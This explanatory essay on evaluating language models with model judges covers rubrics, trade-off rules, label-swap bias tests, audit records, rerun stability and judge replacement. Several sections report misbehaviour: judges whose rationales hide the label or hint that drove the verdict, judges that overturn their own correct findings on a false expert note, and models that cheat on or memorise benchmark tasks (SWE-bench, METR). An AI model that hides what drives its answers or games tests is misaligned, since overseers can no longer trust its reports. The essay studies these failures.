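The scores for most pairs of criteria also had a correlation above 0.93, a pattern Feuer and colleagues call factor collapse. If a judge's scores for all five criteria, including style and correctness, rise and fall together, it is in effect giving one score five times, and the choice of weights hardly matters.

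Neither problem shows up on a leaderboard. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, with a strong preference counting three times as much as a weak one. It then gives each model a single strength $\theta$, much like an Elo rating in chess, so that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

Rating each model with a single number always produces a clean ranking, even if some of the judge's preferences were circular. When the researchers repeated their regression on the final rankings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. They argue that the rating step creates an illusion of stability.

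The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it seems, because averages over hundreds of queries are bound to fit better than single verdicts. Errors in both directions cancel out in the averages, as they did in Yorke's reruns. The smooth ranking is misleading only if readers take it as proof that the individual verdicts follow the rubric.

#### Other explanations

Judges could produce unexplained variance by following their instructions. The prompt included an instruction to consider, before the final verdict, how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that did so would weight style more heavily for a poem than for a proof, so a single set of weights would fit its verdicts poorly. But with the same prompt, only 26% of the variance in GPT-4o mini's verdicts was unexplained. And if the criteria are as closely related as the correlations suggest, reweighting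 them would barely change the total. Noise is therefore a more likely explanation for most of DeepSeek's unexplained 90%.

Some of that noise came from failures to read the judge's answer. In the set-ups without reasoning, the program failed to extract 13% to 21% of DeepSeek's scores and recorded each failure as "no preference". If it extracted the criterion scores but not the overall verdict, the false tie counted as unexplained variance.

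The high correlations may be partly real. The models behind them ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A very weak model tends to write answers that are wrong, incomplete and badly written, and an accurate judge would give them low scores on all three. The rubric also links correctness to conciseness, because it states that short answers typically score higher on both.

Educational researchers use the term halo for the part of the correlation between criterion scores that real differences in quality don't explain. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it for 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on student essays with several sub-scores. When judges and people scored the same essays on the same scales, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers. An earlier comparison, which used different essays and scales for the two groups,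 suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained human markers. Sunkavalli regards the question as still open. In the same study, scoring each quality in a separate call halved the halo, which is another reason to grade criteria one at a time.

The four judges that Feuer and colleagues tested are old or small by late-2026 standards, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. GPT-6.1 Sol detected the conflict in all 400 TradeoffBench cases, so it can score criteria separately when each one is easy to check. It missed conflicts on MultiPref, which suggests that it does less well with broad qualities such as helpfulness, although the human scores there are open to dispute.

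### Choosing a trade-off rule

Two summaries of the invented incident report can be used to compare the options. Summary A meets three of the five criteria. It states the cause and the number of customers and adds no claims of its own, but it leaves out the next action and runs over 80 words. Summary B meets four, missing only the criterion on added claims, because it says that no card details leaked, which isn't in the report.

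| Trade-off rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | B wins, 0.80 to 0.60 |
| 0.40 for adding no claims, 0.15 for each other criterion | A wins, 0.70 to 0.60 |
| An added claim disqualifies a summary | A wins |
| Strict Pareto | Undetermined |
| Holistic verdict with a declared premise | Either, with the trade-off stated |

If the author uses weights, a program should apply them to the judge's criterion scores. The same scores then always give the same verdict, and she can try other weights without running the judge again. She can also work out which weights change the winner. If the other four criteria share the remaining weight equally, A wins when the ban on added claims carries more than a third of the total. If she is unsure whether that ban should carry a quarter or a half, the verdict depends on which she chooses.

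Combining the scores in code won't improve the scores themselves. When Pan and colleagues applied the Pareto rule in code to 1,399 of Qwen3 8B's judgments, seven verdicts changed, all from a winner to "undetermined". Five of these were on pairs for which a person had given an overall preference, and the original verdict was wrong in three and right in two.

A veto is the better choice for a fault that no merit should offset. The operations manager had already included one in her rubric when she wrote that a single unsupported claim "fails the summary". A related option is a strict order of priority, in which the second criterion matters only if the outputs tie on the first. As Pan and colleagues note, vetoes and priorities need separate rules because an ordinary weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another.

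Vetoes also make the judge's mistakes more serious. In a weighted sum, one wrong decision lowers an output's score by only that criterion's weight, but a wrong veto rejects the output. Suppose a rubric has five vetoes, and the judge wrongly applies each one to 5% of good outputs. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of good outputs will fail. An author should therefore keep vetoes for a few serious faults that the judge can detect reliably.

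"Undetermined" is the right result when reasonable weightings favour different outputs and nobody has chosen a weighting. It should be a separate option from a tie, because tied outputs are equally good on every criterion or in total, while the outputs in an undetermined pair may differ a great deal. The result is only useful if it leads to further action, such as human review. A developer who needs a winner for every pair will have to add a trade-off rule.

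A holistic verdict suits cases where the right trade-off depends on the details. An extra 15 words may not matter in a summary for an engineer but could matter a lot in a text message. The judge can weigh such details case by case, provided it states its premise, for example "A wins because a false reassurance is worse than a missing next step." A reader can then disagree with the premise without redoing the grading. But the judge may contradict that premise in a later case. If a premise keeps coming up, the rubric's author can approve it, add it to the rubric and let a program apply it from then on.

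## What a judge's written reasons show

A judge might write that one summary wins "because a false reassurance is worse than a missing next step". A reader can agree or disagree with that sentence, but she can't tell from it whether the judge chose the summary for that reason or would have chosen it anyway. Three things are easily confused here:

- The **rationale** is the short explanation that a judge returns beside its verdict.
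- The **reasoning trace** is the longer text that some models produce while working towards an answer. Not every provider lets users see it.
- The **causes** are whatever in the prompt and the model made the verdict come out one way and not the other.

Anyone with access can read a judge's rationale or trace, but the causes of its verdict can't be observed directly. Researchers test for them by changing one thing in the prompt and checking whether the verdict changes.

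### Why a plausible reason may not be the cause

Suppose a judge always picks the answer with the more recent date. Given two decent answers, A dated 2025 and B dated 1950, it picks A and writes that A is clearer. When the dates are swapped, it picks B and writes that B has more detail. Two decent answers usually have different merits, so both remarks may be true, and neither would lead a reader to suspect that the judge chose by date.

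A language model writes from beginning to end, so if a judge is prompted to give its verdict before its reason, the reason can't have influenced the verdict. A reason that comes first can influence it, but the judge may already favor one answer when it starts writing and produce a reason to match.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that when they biased models towards a particular answer, the models' step-by-step explanations supported that answer without mentioning the bias. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models often followed a hint planted in the prompt but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning traces.

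### Swapping the labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to six judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B. The test used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a benchmark for creative writing.

After each pair of texts, the prompt added a made-up label for each one, for example dating the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. Other labels gave the text's source (such as a human or a language model) or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

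They report two figures. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that refer to the label. The verdict shift rate is, by their definition, the share of verdicts that change after the swap, but their tables give a net difference. For the date labels, it is

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{new, old}) - P(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{old, new})$$

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives the rates behind one of these shifts. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer had the newer date, and in 42% after the dates were swapped. This shift of 30 percentage points means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed. More may have changed, because 35 changes towards the newer label and 5 away from it would produce the same shift.

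Results for the date labels varied widely:

| Judge | ELI5: shift (points) | ELI5: rationales mentioning the date | LitBench: shift (points) | LitBench: rationales mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on the stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the dates. Someone reading only the rationales of GPT-4o, Llama or Claude would have concluded that the dates had no effect.

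More than half of Qwen's ELI5 rationales mentioned the date, and its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so acknowledging a label doesn't stop the label from affecting the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues don't report whether the rationales that mentioned the date accompanied the verdicts that changed.

The opposite mismatch also occurred with ethnicity labels on ELI5. Gemma mentioned the label in 25% of rationales and Qwen in 46%, but their shifts were 0 and −3 points. A net shift near zero could hide changes in both directions. Even so, whether a rationale mentions a label is weak evidence of whether the label affected the outcome.

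#### How much the label swaps prove

The prompt called for only a brief reason. A label that decides a close call may still be a small part of the judge's overall assessment, and a one-sentence reason will naturally describe the larger part. That could explain many of the omissions, though it is still striking that none of the 200 rationales mentioned the label.

The date's irrelevance is also debatable. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge can't know that the label is false. This defense is weaker for short stories, where the judges also shifted. And a judge with a good reason to prefer the newer text could have stated that reason.

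The labels were artificial, and few real prompts would describe an answer as written in 1950. The researchers also don't report rerunning the same prompts unchanged. Random changes tend to cancel out in a net figure, so they can't easily explain a shift of 30 points, but with 100 pairs a shift of a few points could be chance. All six judges are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Testing the explanation as well as the verdict

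Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn the label swap into a formal requirement called cue invariance. Let $X$ be the texts, $C$ the irrelevant cues, $r$ the judge's ranking and $e$ its explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if

$$P(r \mid X, C) = P(r \mid X)$$

$$E[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = E[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

where $\phi$ is some measurable property of the explanation, such as whether its wording favors the side that the label favors. The first equation requires that cues leave the ranking unchanged, and the second requires that they leave the explanation unchanged on average. Tapwal and colleagues regard this as necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every label and still misdescribe how it reached its verdict.

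They compared five conditions:

- no labels
- labels that attribute summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional summarising program
- the same labels reversed
- placebo labels, which look credible but carry no information
- reversed labels first, followed by a correction

The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used two paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who compared 100 sampled pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 1,000, in which a judge with a simple "which is better overall" prompt chose summary 1:

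| Judge | No labels | Labels | Labels reversed | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels changed the verdicts, but a preference for language models can't fully explain the change. If it did, reversing the labels would have made the judges choose summary 2, but they still mostly chose summary 1. The paper's main text and appendix interpret this result differently. Adding almost any label seems to have changed the judges' choices, but the experiment doesn't show why.

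Even when the verdict stayed the same, the wording of the explanations reportedly differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. This figure deserves little weight, because two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts are unlikely to be at least as close to opposite as to unrelated.

#### Evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also tried two remedies. The simpler one was to list four criteria in the prompt (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency). In the other, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, scored the summaries from those notes alone, and then gave a verdict.

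To test the remedies, they padded one summary with redundant text. Padding raised its share of verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under the simple prompt, depending on the judge, and by 9 to 14 points when the prompt named the criteria. When judges had to give evidence first, the rise was at most 2 points. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had similar effects. The four criteria were single words with no description of what earns a score, and a judge can easily mistake extra length for completeness or a confident tone for fluency. A rubric with observable criteria would make these mistakes less likely, but the experiment didn't include one.

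The evidence-first judges also largely ignored the labels, but they called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. A tie is usually the right answer for near-identical summaries, but the paper doesn't establish whether these judges would still pick the better summary when the quality differs and a label favors the worse one. A judge that calls nearly every pair a tie would also ignore the labels, but it would be useless for finding the better summary.

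### Stronger judges and longer traces

Newer judges have overcome some of these weaknesses. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Like Yorke, they subtracted the verdict changes that also occurred when they repeated an identical prompt. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

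Invented citations, however, swayed the newer judges at least as much as the older ones, and adding one to the better answer could make it lose. Lukassen and colleagues note that distrusting the citations may be reasonable, since some were implausible. They didn't measure whether the judges' explanations mentioned the citation, so their study can't show whether newer judges' explanations disclose more of what affects their verdicts.

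Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, looked more closely at what judges write. Their judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, could run code or query a database to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers ran each check three times and took the majority verdict, then repeated the process with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, the false note overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts.

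In one case, the agent had to migrate 200 rows of a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then deferred to the expert and failed the agent. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, the judge likewise stated the right conclusion in its own words and then overrode it. Another model classified the changes, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the written record was useful in these cases because a reader could see that the judge's findings contradicted its verdict.

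Traces can also reveal more than short explanations. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models on answering questions, not judging, and planted hints in their prompts. Keyword matching found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Keyword matching is crude, and two more elaborate classifiers in the same study gave overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a model that labelled reasoning traces had a kappa of only 0.30 to 0.46 with human annotators on categories that included the acknowledgment of bias. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers measured it.

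A trace can also show a model resisting a cue. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked a question about proteins and attributed a wrong answer to a Harvard history professor. A reader can check each step in DeepSeek-R1's trace, which mentioned the professor's answer, compared it with the model's own information about proteins, and rejected it.

A reasoning model's trace may not match its final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) collected cases in which a model under pressure reached the correct answer in its trace and then gave a different one. GPT-4o reviewed 100 of these traces and also found the correct answer in 86, while 13 were too ambiguous to classify.

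Even when a judge's written reasoning names a cue and agrees with the verdict, it doesn't prove what caused the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how often models acknowledge bias, notes that its own measure has this limit. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), all existing tests of faithfulness rely on observable behavior, and none directly verifies that the written steps match the model's internal computation.

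### What written reasons are good for

A judge's reason can be useful to a rubric's author even if it didn't cause the verdict. Suppose a summary of the invented incident report ends with "Engineers will automate certificate renewal." The judge fails it on the criterion "names the next action" and gives the missing deadline as the reason. The criterion doesn't require a deadline, so either the judge misapplied it or the author forgot to add that requirement. The author can reword the criterion and have the summary graded again.

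Reasons also help show why judges disagree. If another summary puts the number of affected customers at "about 1,200", one judge may pass it because the report's figure of 1,240 rounds to that, while another fails it because the numbers differ. The author can see from these reasons that the rubric has to state whether rounding is allowed, which she couldn't learn from the verdicts alone.

Finally, a reason can contain checkable claims. If the judge writes that the summary has 2,140 customers and the report 1,240, a reader can confirm the error by comparing the two documents, whatever led the judge to mention it. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, argues that only a rubric makes every reason checkable against a criterion. It treats an invalid quotation as an error by the grading system, which should lead to a repeat run, an abstention or a human examiner, but never to a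 lower mark. A program can check the quotations, as in RULERS.

A developer can also test a stated reason by fixing the fault it names. If the judge fails a summary for giving the wrong customer number, the developer can correct the number and run the judge again. If the summary passes, and keeps passing on reruns, the number affected the verdict. If it still fails, the stated reason may have been false, or the summary may have a second fault.

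*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) shows how common it can be for an explanation to be true but incomplete. Twenty language models explained decisions that had already been determined by a set of rules. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing because its assets were too high and it owned a suitable home. A model mentioned only the assets, so the family could have brought them under the limit and been refused again. Of the explanations that fully covered one true reason, 37% would have left the person without a way to change the decision. Most of these cases had several reasons. The models were explaining exact rules, not their own judgments, but a judge's rationale can be incomplete in the same way.

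### Why reasons need swap tests beside them

Checking each stated reason can't reveal that a judge applies its standard unevenly. Suppose two summaries both leave out the next action. One is labeled with the name of a famous model and the other with the name of an unknown one, and the judge mentions the omission only for the unknown model. A person who checks the rationale will find the fault is real and may approve the verdict, especially if the explanation is well written, even though the judge failed to mention the same fault in the other summary.

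A swap test can detect whether names influence a judge's verdicts. The developer keeps the outputs fixed, swaps the names and counts how many verdicts change in each direction. She also reruns the original prompts to count how many verdicts change anyway, and subtracts those changes. She then counts how often the rationales mention the names, to see whether a reader could have noticed the effect without the test.

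The labels worth testing are those the judge will see in practice, such as a model's name, an author's job title or a note from an earlier reviewer. If the judge doesn't need a label, the simplest remedy is to remove it from the prompt. An earlier reviewer's note is harder to handle because it may be right. Brown and colleagues found that simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes but also prevented some helpful corrections.

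Some features can't be swapped without changing others. Rewriting an answer in a different tone may also change its clarity, so either could have caused a changed verdict. Swap tests also cover only the influences that someone thought to test. A judge's verdicts may stay the same when names, dates and job titles are swapped, but still depend on some other feature of the output.

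## The record needed to check a verdict later

A developer can run a swap test on last month's verdicts only if she still has the prompts the judge received. For that she needs an audit trail, a stored record that lets someone who wasn't there for the grading reconstruct, check and rerun a verdict. The record must show what the judge graded, by which rule and on what evidence, and identify the judge precisely enough that it can be called again.

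### What to store

| Stored item | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| The output and any source documents | What did the judge grade? |
| The rubric, with its version and hash | Which standard applied, and has anyone edited it since? |
| The full prompt as sent | What else did the judge see, such as names, dates or a reviewer's note? |
| The judge's exact version, settings and call date | Which model gave the verdict, and how could someone call it again? |
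| The raw reply | Did the program read the judge's answer correctly? |
| The decision and evidence for each criterion | Which passage supports which decision? |
| The trade-off rule | How did the decisions lead to the verdict? |
| Failed and repeated calls | How many attempts were there, and what happened to the others? |
| Human overrides | Who changed what, when and why? |

Without the judge's raw reply, nobody can check whether a program extracted the verdict correctly. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. When the small model Qwen3 1.7B debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But the program had stored only the verdicts. When it couldn't read a judge's first reply, it recorded a vote for answer A, and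 when it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from unreadable first replies, and nobody can work out how much without running the debates again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they include raw outputs and parsing failures in their list of what to report.

Failed calls can also be common. In an early test in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), the program couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, mostly because the judge repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Requiring a fixed output format nearly eliminated the failures. If a developer stores only the successful calls, a reader can't tell how many attempts the results leave out.

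It is sometimes hard to establish which version of the judge was used. The released files for *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) include the name used to call each model, the call date and, where the provider returned one, the specific version that responded. Some commercial providers reveal little about the version, so the developer can't complete that part of the record.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader checklist of 45 questions. Some cover the judge's version, settings and date of access, the parts of the prompt, and how the final score is calculated. Others cover whether the evaluators changed their criteria while tuning the judge, and when they decided to stop tuning. The answers describe an evaluation as a whole, so a developer still needs a separate record for each verdict.

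### A record for the incident summary

The invented summary from earlier gave the number of affected customers as 2,140, while the report gave 1,240. Its record might look like this, with all details again invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Summary 0412, full text; incident report of 3 March, full text |
| Rubric | Version 1.2, hash beginning 7c1e |
| Prompts | Four, one per criterion, full text; a program counts the words |
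| Judge | Model version dated 14 January, temperature 0, called on 5 March |
| Calls | Five; the first reply about the cause hit the length limit, so the program repeated that call |
| Raw replies | All five, full text |
| States the cause | Met: "An expired security certificate" |
| Gives the number of customers affected | Met: "2,140 customers" |
| Adds no claim absent from the report | Not met: "2,140 customers"; report: "1,240 customers could not pay" |
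| Names the next action | Not met; closest passage is sentence 3, which covers only the repair |
| Has at most 80 words | Met: 25 words |
| Trade-off rule | One unsupported claim fails the summary |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Override | 6 March, operations manager: number of customers changed to "not met" because the number is wrong; verdict unchanged |

An outsider can work out the verdict from these decisions without calling the judge. She can also see that the wrong number alone was enough to fail the summary, so its writer would need to correct the number even after adding the next action. The manager's override doesn't change the verdict, but it shows a gap in the rubric, because the second criterion requires a number but not the right one. Keeping the judge's original decision beside the correction lets other people find that gap too.

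### Reconstructing a verdict and reproducing it

A reader reconstructs a verdict by following the stored record from the output to the result, without any new grading. She reproduces it by sending the same prompt to the same judge and checking whether the verdict matches. If the files are complete, she can reconstruct a verdict years later, even if the judge no longer exists. But reconstruction can't show whether the judge would have given the same verdict on a second attempt.

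There are weaker checks between these two that sound similar. The archive for *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) includes a replay for one audit of 1,224 judge calls. The replay confirms that the counts and hashes match, but it doesn't reread the raw replies or call a judge. It can reveal missing or altered files, but not a verdict the program originally misread.

Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe an open-source tool that saves a metadata file with every evaluation. The file contains:

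- the exact command and all settings, including defaults
- start and end times
- the version of the tool's own code and of the other software it uses
- hashes of the judge's prompts and of the list of selected questions
- counts of wins, losses, ties and missing results
- a list of all other files from the run, with their sizes

The tool saves the individual results in a separate table. When the data are available, it also records how many tokens the models used and which texts it cut short.

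In the published example, two models answered 30 questions. One of them had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing results, and the file gives its win rate as 0.143. The counts let a reader work out the rule behind that figure. With half a point for a tie, the model earned 4 points from the 28 available results, and 4/28 is 0.143. Counting the missing results as losses would have given 0.133, and counting them as wins would have given 0.200.

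A prompt hash lets a reader detect that two runs used different prompts, but seeing what changed requires the actual text. Lushtaku and colleagues claim that the metadata are enough to fully reconstruct any evaluation, but they acknowledge that some things aren't reproducible, including small variations in GPU calculations and a provider's changes to a hosted model.

### Running the same judge again

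The usual way to keep a judge stable is to fix its version and set the temperature to 0. Ayyagari did both with four judges on Google's cloud platform and repeated each grading ten times. The ten models' answers stayed the same throughout, so any change in a verdict came from the judge.

The main measure was the flip rate, the share of run pairs in which a judge gave different verdicts on the same item. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If a judge picks A in eight runs and B in two, 16 of those pairs differ, so the flip rate is 36%.

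On the Arena-Hard prompts, the average flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These averages combine many stable verdicts with a few very unstable ones. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one item in eight. The other items got the same verdict all ten times.

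Most of this variation cancelled out in Gemini's rankings, where the top model, top three and top five were the same in every run. The two Sonnet judges were less steady, and about half the time two of their runs put different models in the top three or top five. Ayyagari suspects the variation comes from how cloud servers process many requests together, but didn't test this. Other providers' systems may behave differently.

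If an auditor reruns a single verdict once, a different result is weak evidence that something was wrong with the original. A matching result is also weak evidence that the verdict is stable, because a judge that picks A 60% of the time will often pick A twice. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for a leaderboard. An auditor could do the same for a disputed verdict and report the split, for example four passes and one fail.

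A rerun may also return a saved copy of the first reply instead of a new grade. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had judges grade each answer three times and at first found them almost perfectly consistent. The service that passed on the requests had saved the first replies and returned copies of them for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand noticed because the log included an identifier for each response. Without those identifiers, Anand would have concluded that judges' grades hardly ever change between runs.

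The judge may eventually become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older version, but Google withdrew the older one from its platform during the study. If a judge's weights are openly available, an auditor can avoid this problem by keeping a copy, though she still needs the right software and hardware to run it.

### Replacing the judge

When a provider retires a model used as a judge, the developer has to replace it, and a newer judge may not be more accurate. Yang and colleagues used four sets of outputs with known labels to compare four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of another model, MiniMax M2. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a clear improvement, and only on two of the sets. From one MiniMax release to the next, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could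 be due to chance.

The most accurate judge also varied with the type of comparison. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, while two other judges did best on two more general sets. A developer therefore can't choose a replacement judge from a single accuracy figure.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a more serious failure. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. On average, Mistral Small 3.2 scored about half a standard deviation more leniently than 3.1. A developer could not correct this by subtracting a constant, because the new version gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. If a developer had used the scores to select the best 30% of proposals, switching versions would have changed 59% of the selection. A random selection would have changed about 70%,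 so little of the old ranking survived.

Someone who had stored only the average score could not have seen how the new version failed. Its written reasons gave no sign of trouble. It wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when prompted only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It failed at turning those observations into a score, and the failure depended on the setting. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and on code reviews the same version still distinguished good work from bad.

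Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

| Change in the scores | Response |
|---|---|
| All scores move up or down, but the order stays the same | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Outputs change places | Score the old outputs again |
| Most outputs get the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

They estimate that about 200 judge calls on outputs of known quality are enough to identify which change has occurred. They set the test's thresholds after seeing some of their results, which makes the thresholds less certain, but the test also gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

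To compare a new judge with the old one, a developer needs the old outputs, their scores and the original prompts, which an audit trail preserves. She should run the new judge on them before retiring the old one, while she can still rerun the old judge to find out how much of the difference in scores is ordinary variation between runs.

### Whether an improvement is larger than the noise

A record also helps a reader judge whether a small difference between two systems means anything. Anand used about 350,000 judgments to estimate the noise floor of four sets of questions. The noise floor is the smallest difference between two systems' average scores that stands out from the measurement error. Nine judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and Anand calculated the error variance of a system's average score as

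$$V = \frac{a}{Q} + \frac{b}{J} + \frac{c}{QJ} + \frac{d}{QJR}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, $J$ is the number of judges, $R$ is the number of runs, and $a$ to $d$ are variances that Anand estimated from the judgments. The first term is large if systems do well on different questions, and the second is large if judges favour different systems. The third covers combinations of system, question and judge, and the last covers variation between reruns. The noise floor is about $1.96\sqrt{2V}$, with the 2 included because both systems' scores contain error.

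The second term is the part of the error that comes from a judge's particular biases. It doesn't depend on $Q$, so a developer can reduce it only by adding judges, not by adding questions.

With one judge and each set's usual number of questions, the four noise floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Anand then collected 60 improvements reported in published papers. Their median was 0.28 points, below all four floors. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, the conversation test by Zheng and colleagues, were below that test's floor.

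The improvements may still be real. The floor includes disagreement between judges, so it is the right test for a claim that one system is better according to judges in general. The floor is lower for a paper that claims only that GPT-4 scores the new system higher. The nine judges also included one weak model and one old one, chosen for variety. Anand measured the floors with a single generic rubric. MT-Bench's own prompt, with its reference answers and 10-point scale, separated the systems considerably better, so the floor for MT-Bench as people normally use it is probably lower.

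Comparing answers in pairs made judges agree much more about the systems, but an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. Of 53 published differences in win rate, 70% were still below the noise floor for pairwise comparisons.

To apply any of this to a published score, a reader needs to know how many questions, judges and runs the score is based on. In Anand's sample of 628 papers, fewer than a quarter stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

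### Two scores that changed meaning on inspection

Two cases from outside model judging show the value of detailed records most clearly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which software tests decide whether an AI system has fixed a bug. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, which seemed to leave about a fifth of the problems for better models to solve.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 problems, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole set. In one of them, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different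 name failed.

Some passes were suspect too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning trace for one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task didn't state and that it had probably seen in the software's release notes. Further tests showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of the official solutions from memory. The 80.9% figure didn't show whether a failure was due to a faulty test or a pass was due to memory.

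OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. It has since audited that set in a similar way, using models' attempts and records of their failures to find likely flaws.

The second case concerns METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. It gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The difference came from the rule for what counts as success, not from a model judge. A reader who had only one of the figures, without the rule, couldn't have known that the others were possible.

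Finding the cheating also requires records, because a pass or fail shows only the outcome. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US standards agency used AI tools to search the transcripts of its own tests, which record the steps an AI system took, for cheating, which it then fixed.

### What official texts ask for

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its aims include reproducibility and transparency, but its practices are voluntary.

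In July, an international network of government AI institutes published its own guidance on running automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It does not cover how to build the evaluations or interpret their results. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough about how they ran a test for others to interpret the results and assess the test's limits.

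The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't specify what to store for each verdict of a model judge. High-risk AI systems will have to be able to log events automatically once the Act's record-keeping rules apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes marking students' work but not grading another model's output. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers can use the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply.

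A developer who keeps the full record in the first table therefore does so mostly by choice. Other laws or a contract may require more, for instance if the judge's verdict affects a person's job or medical care.

### Privacy, storage and leaked tests

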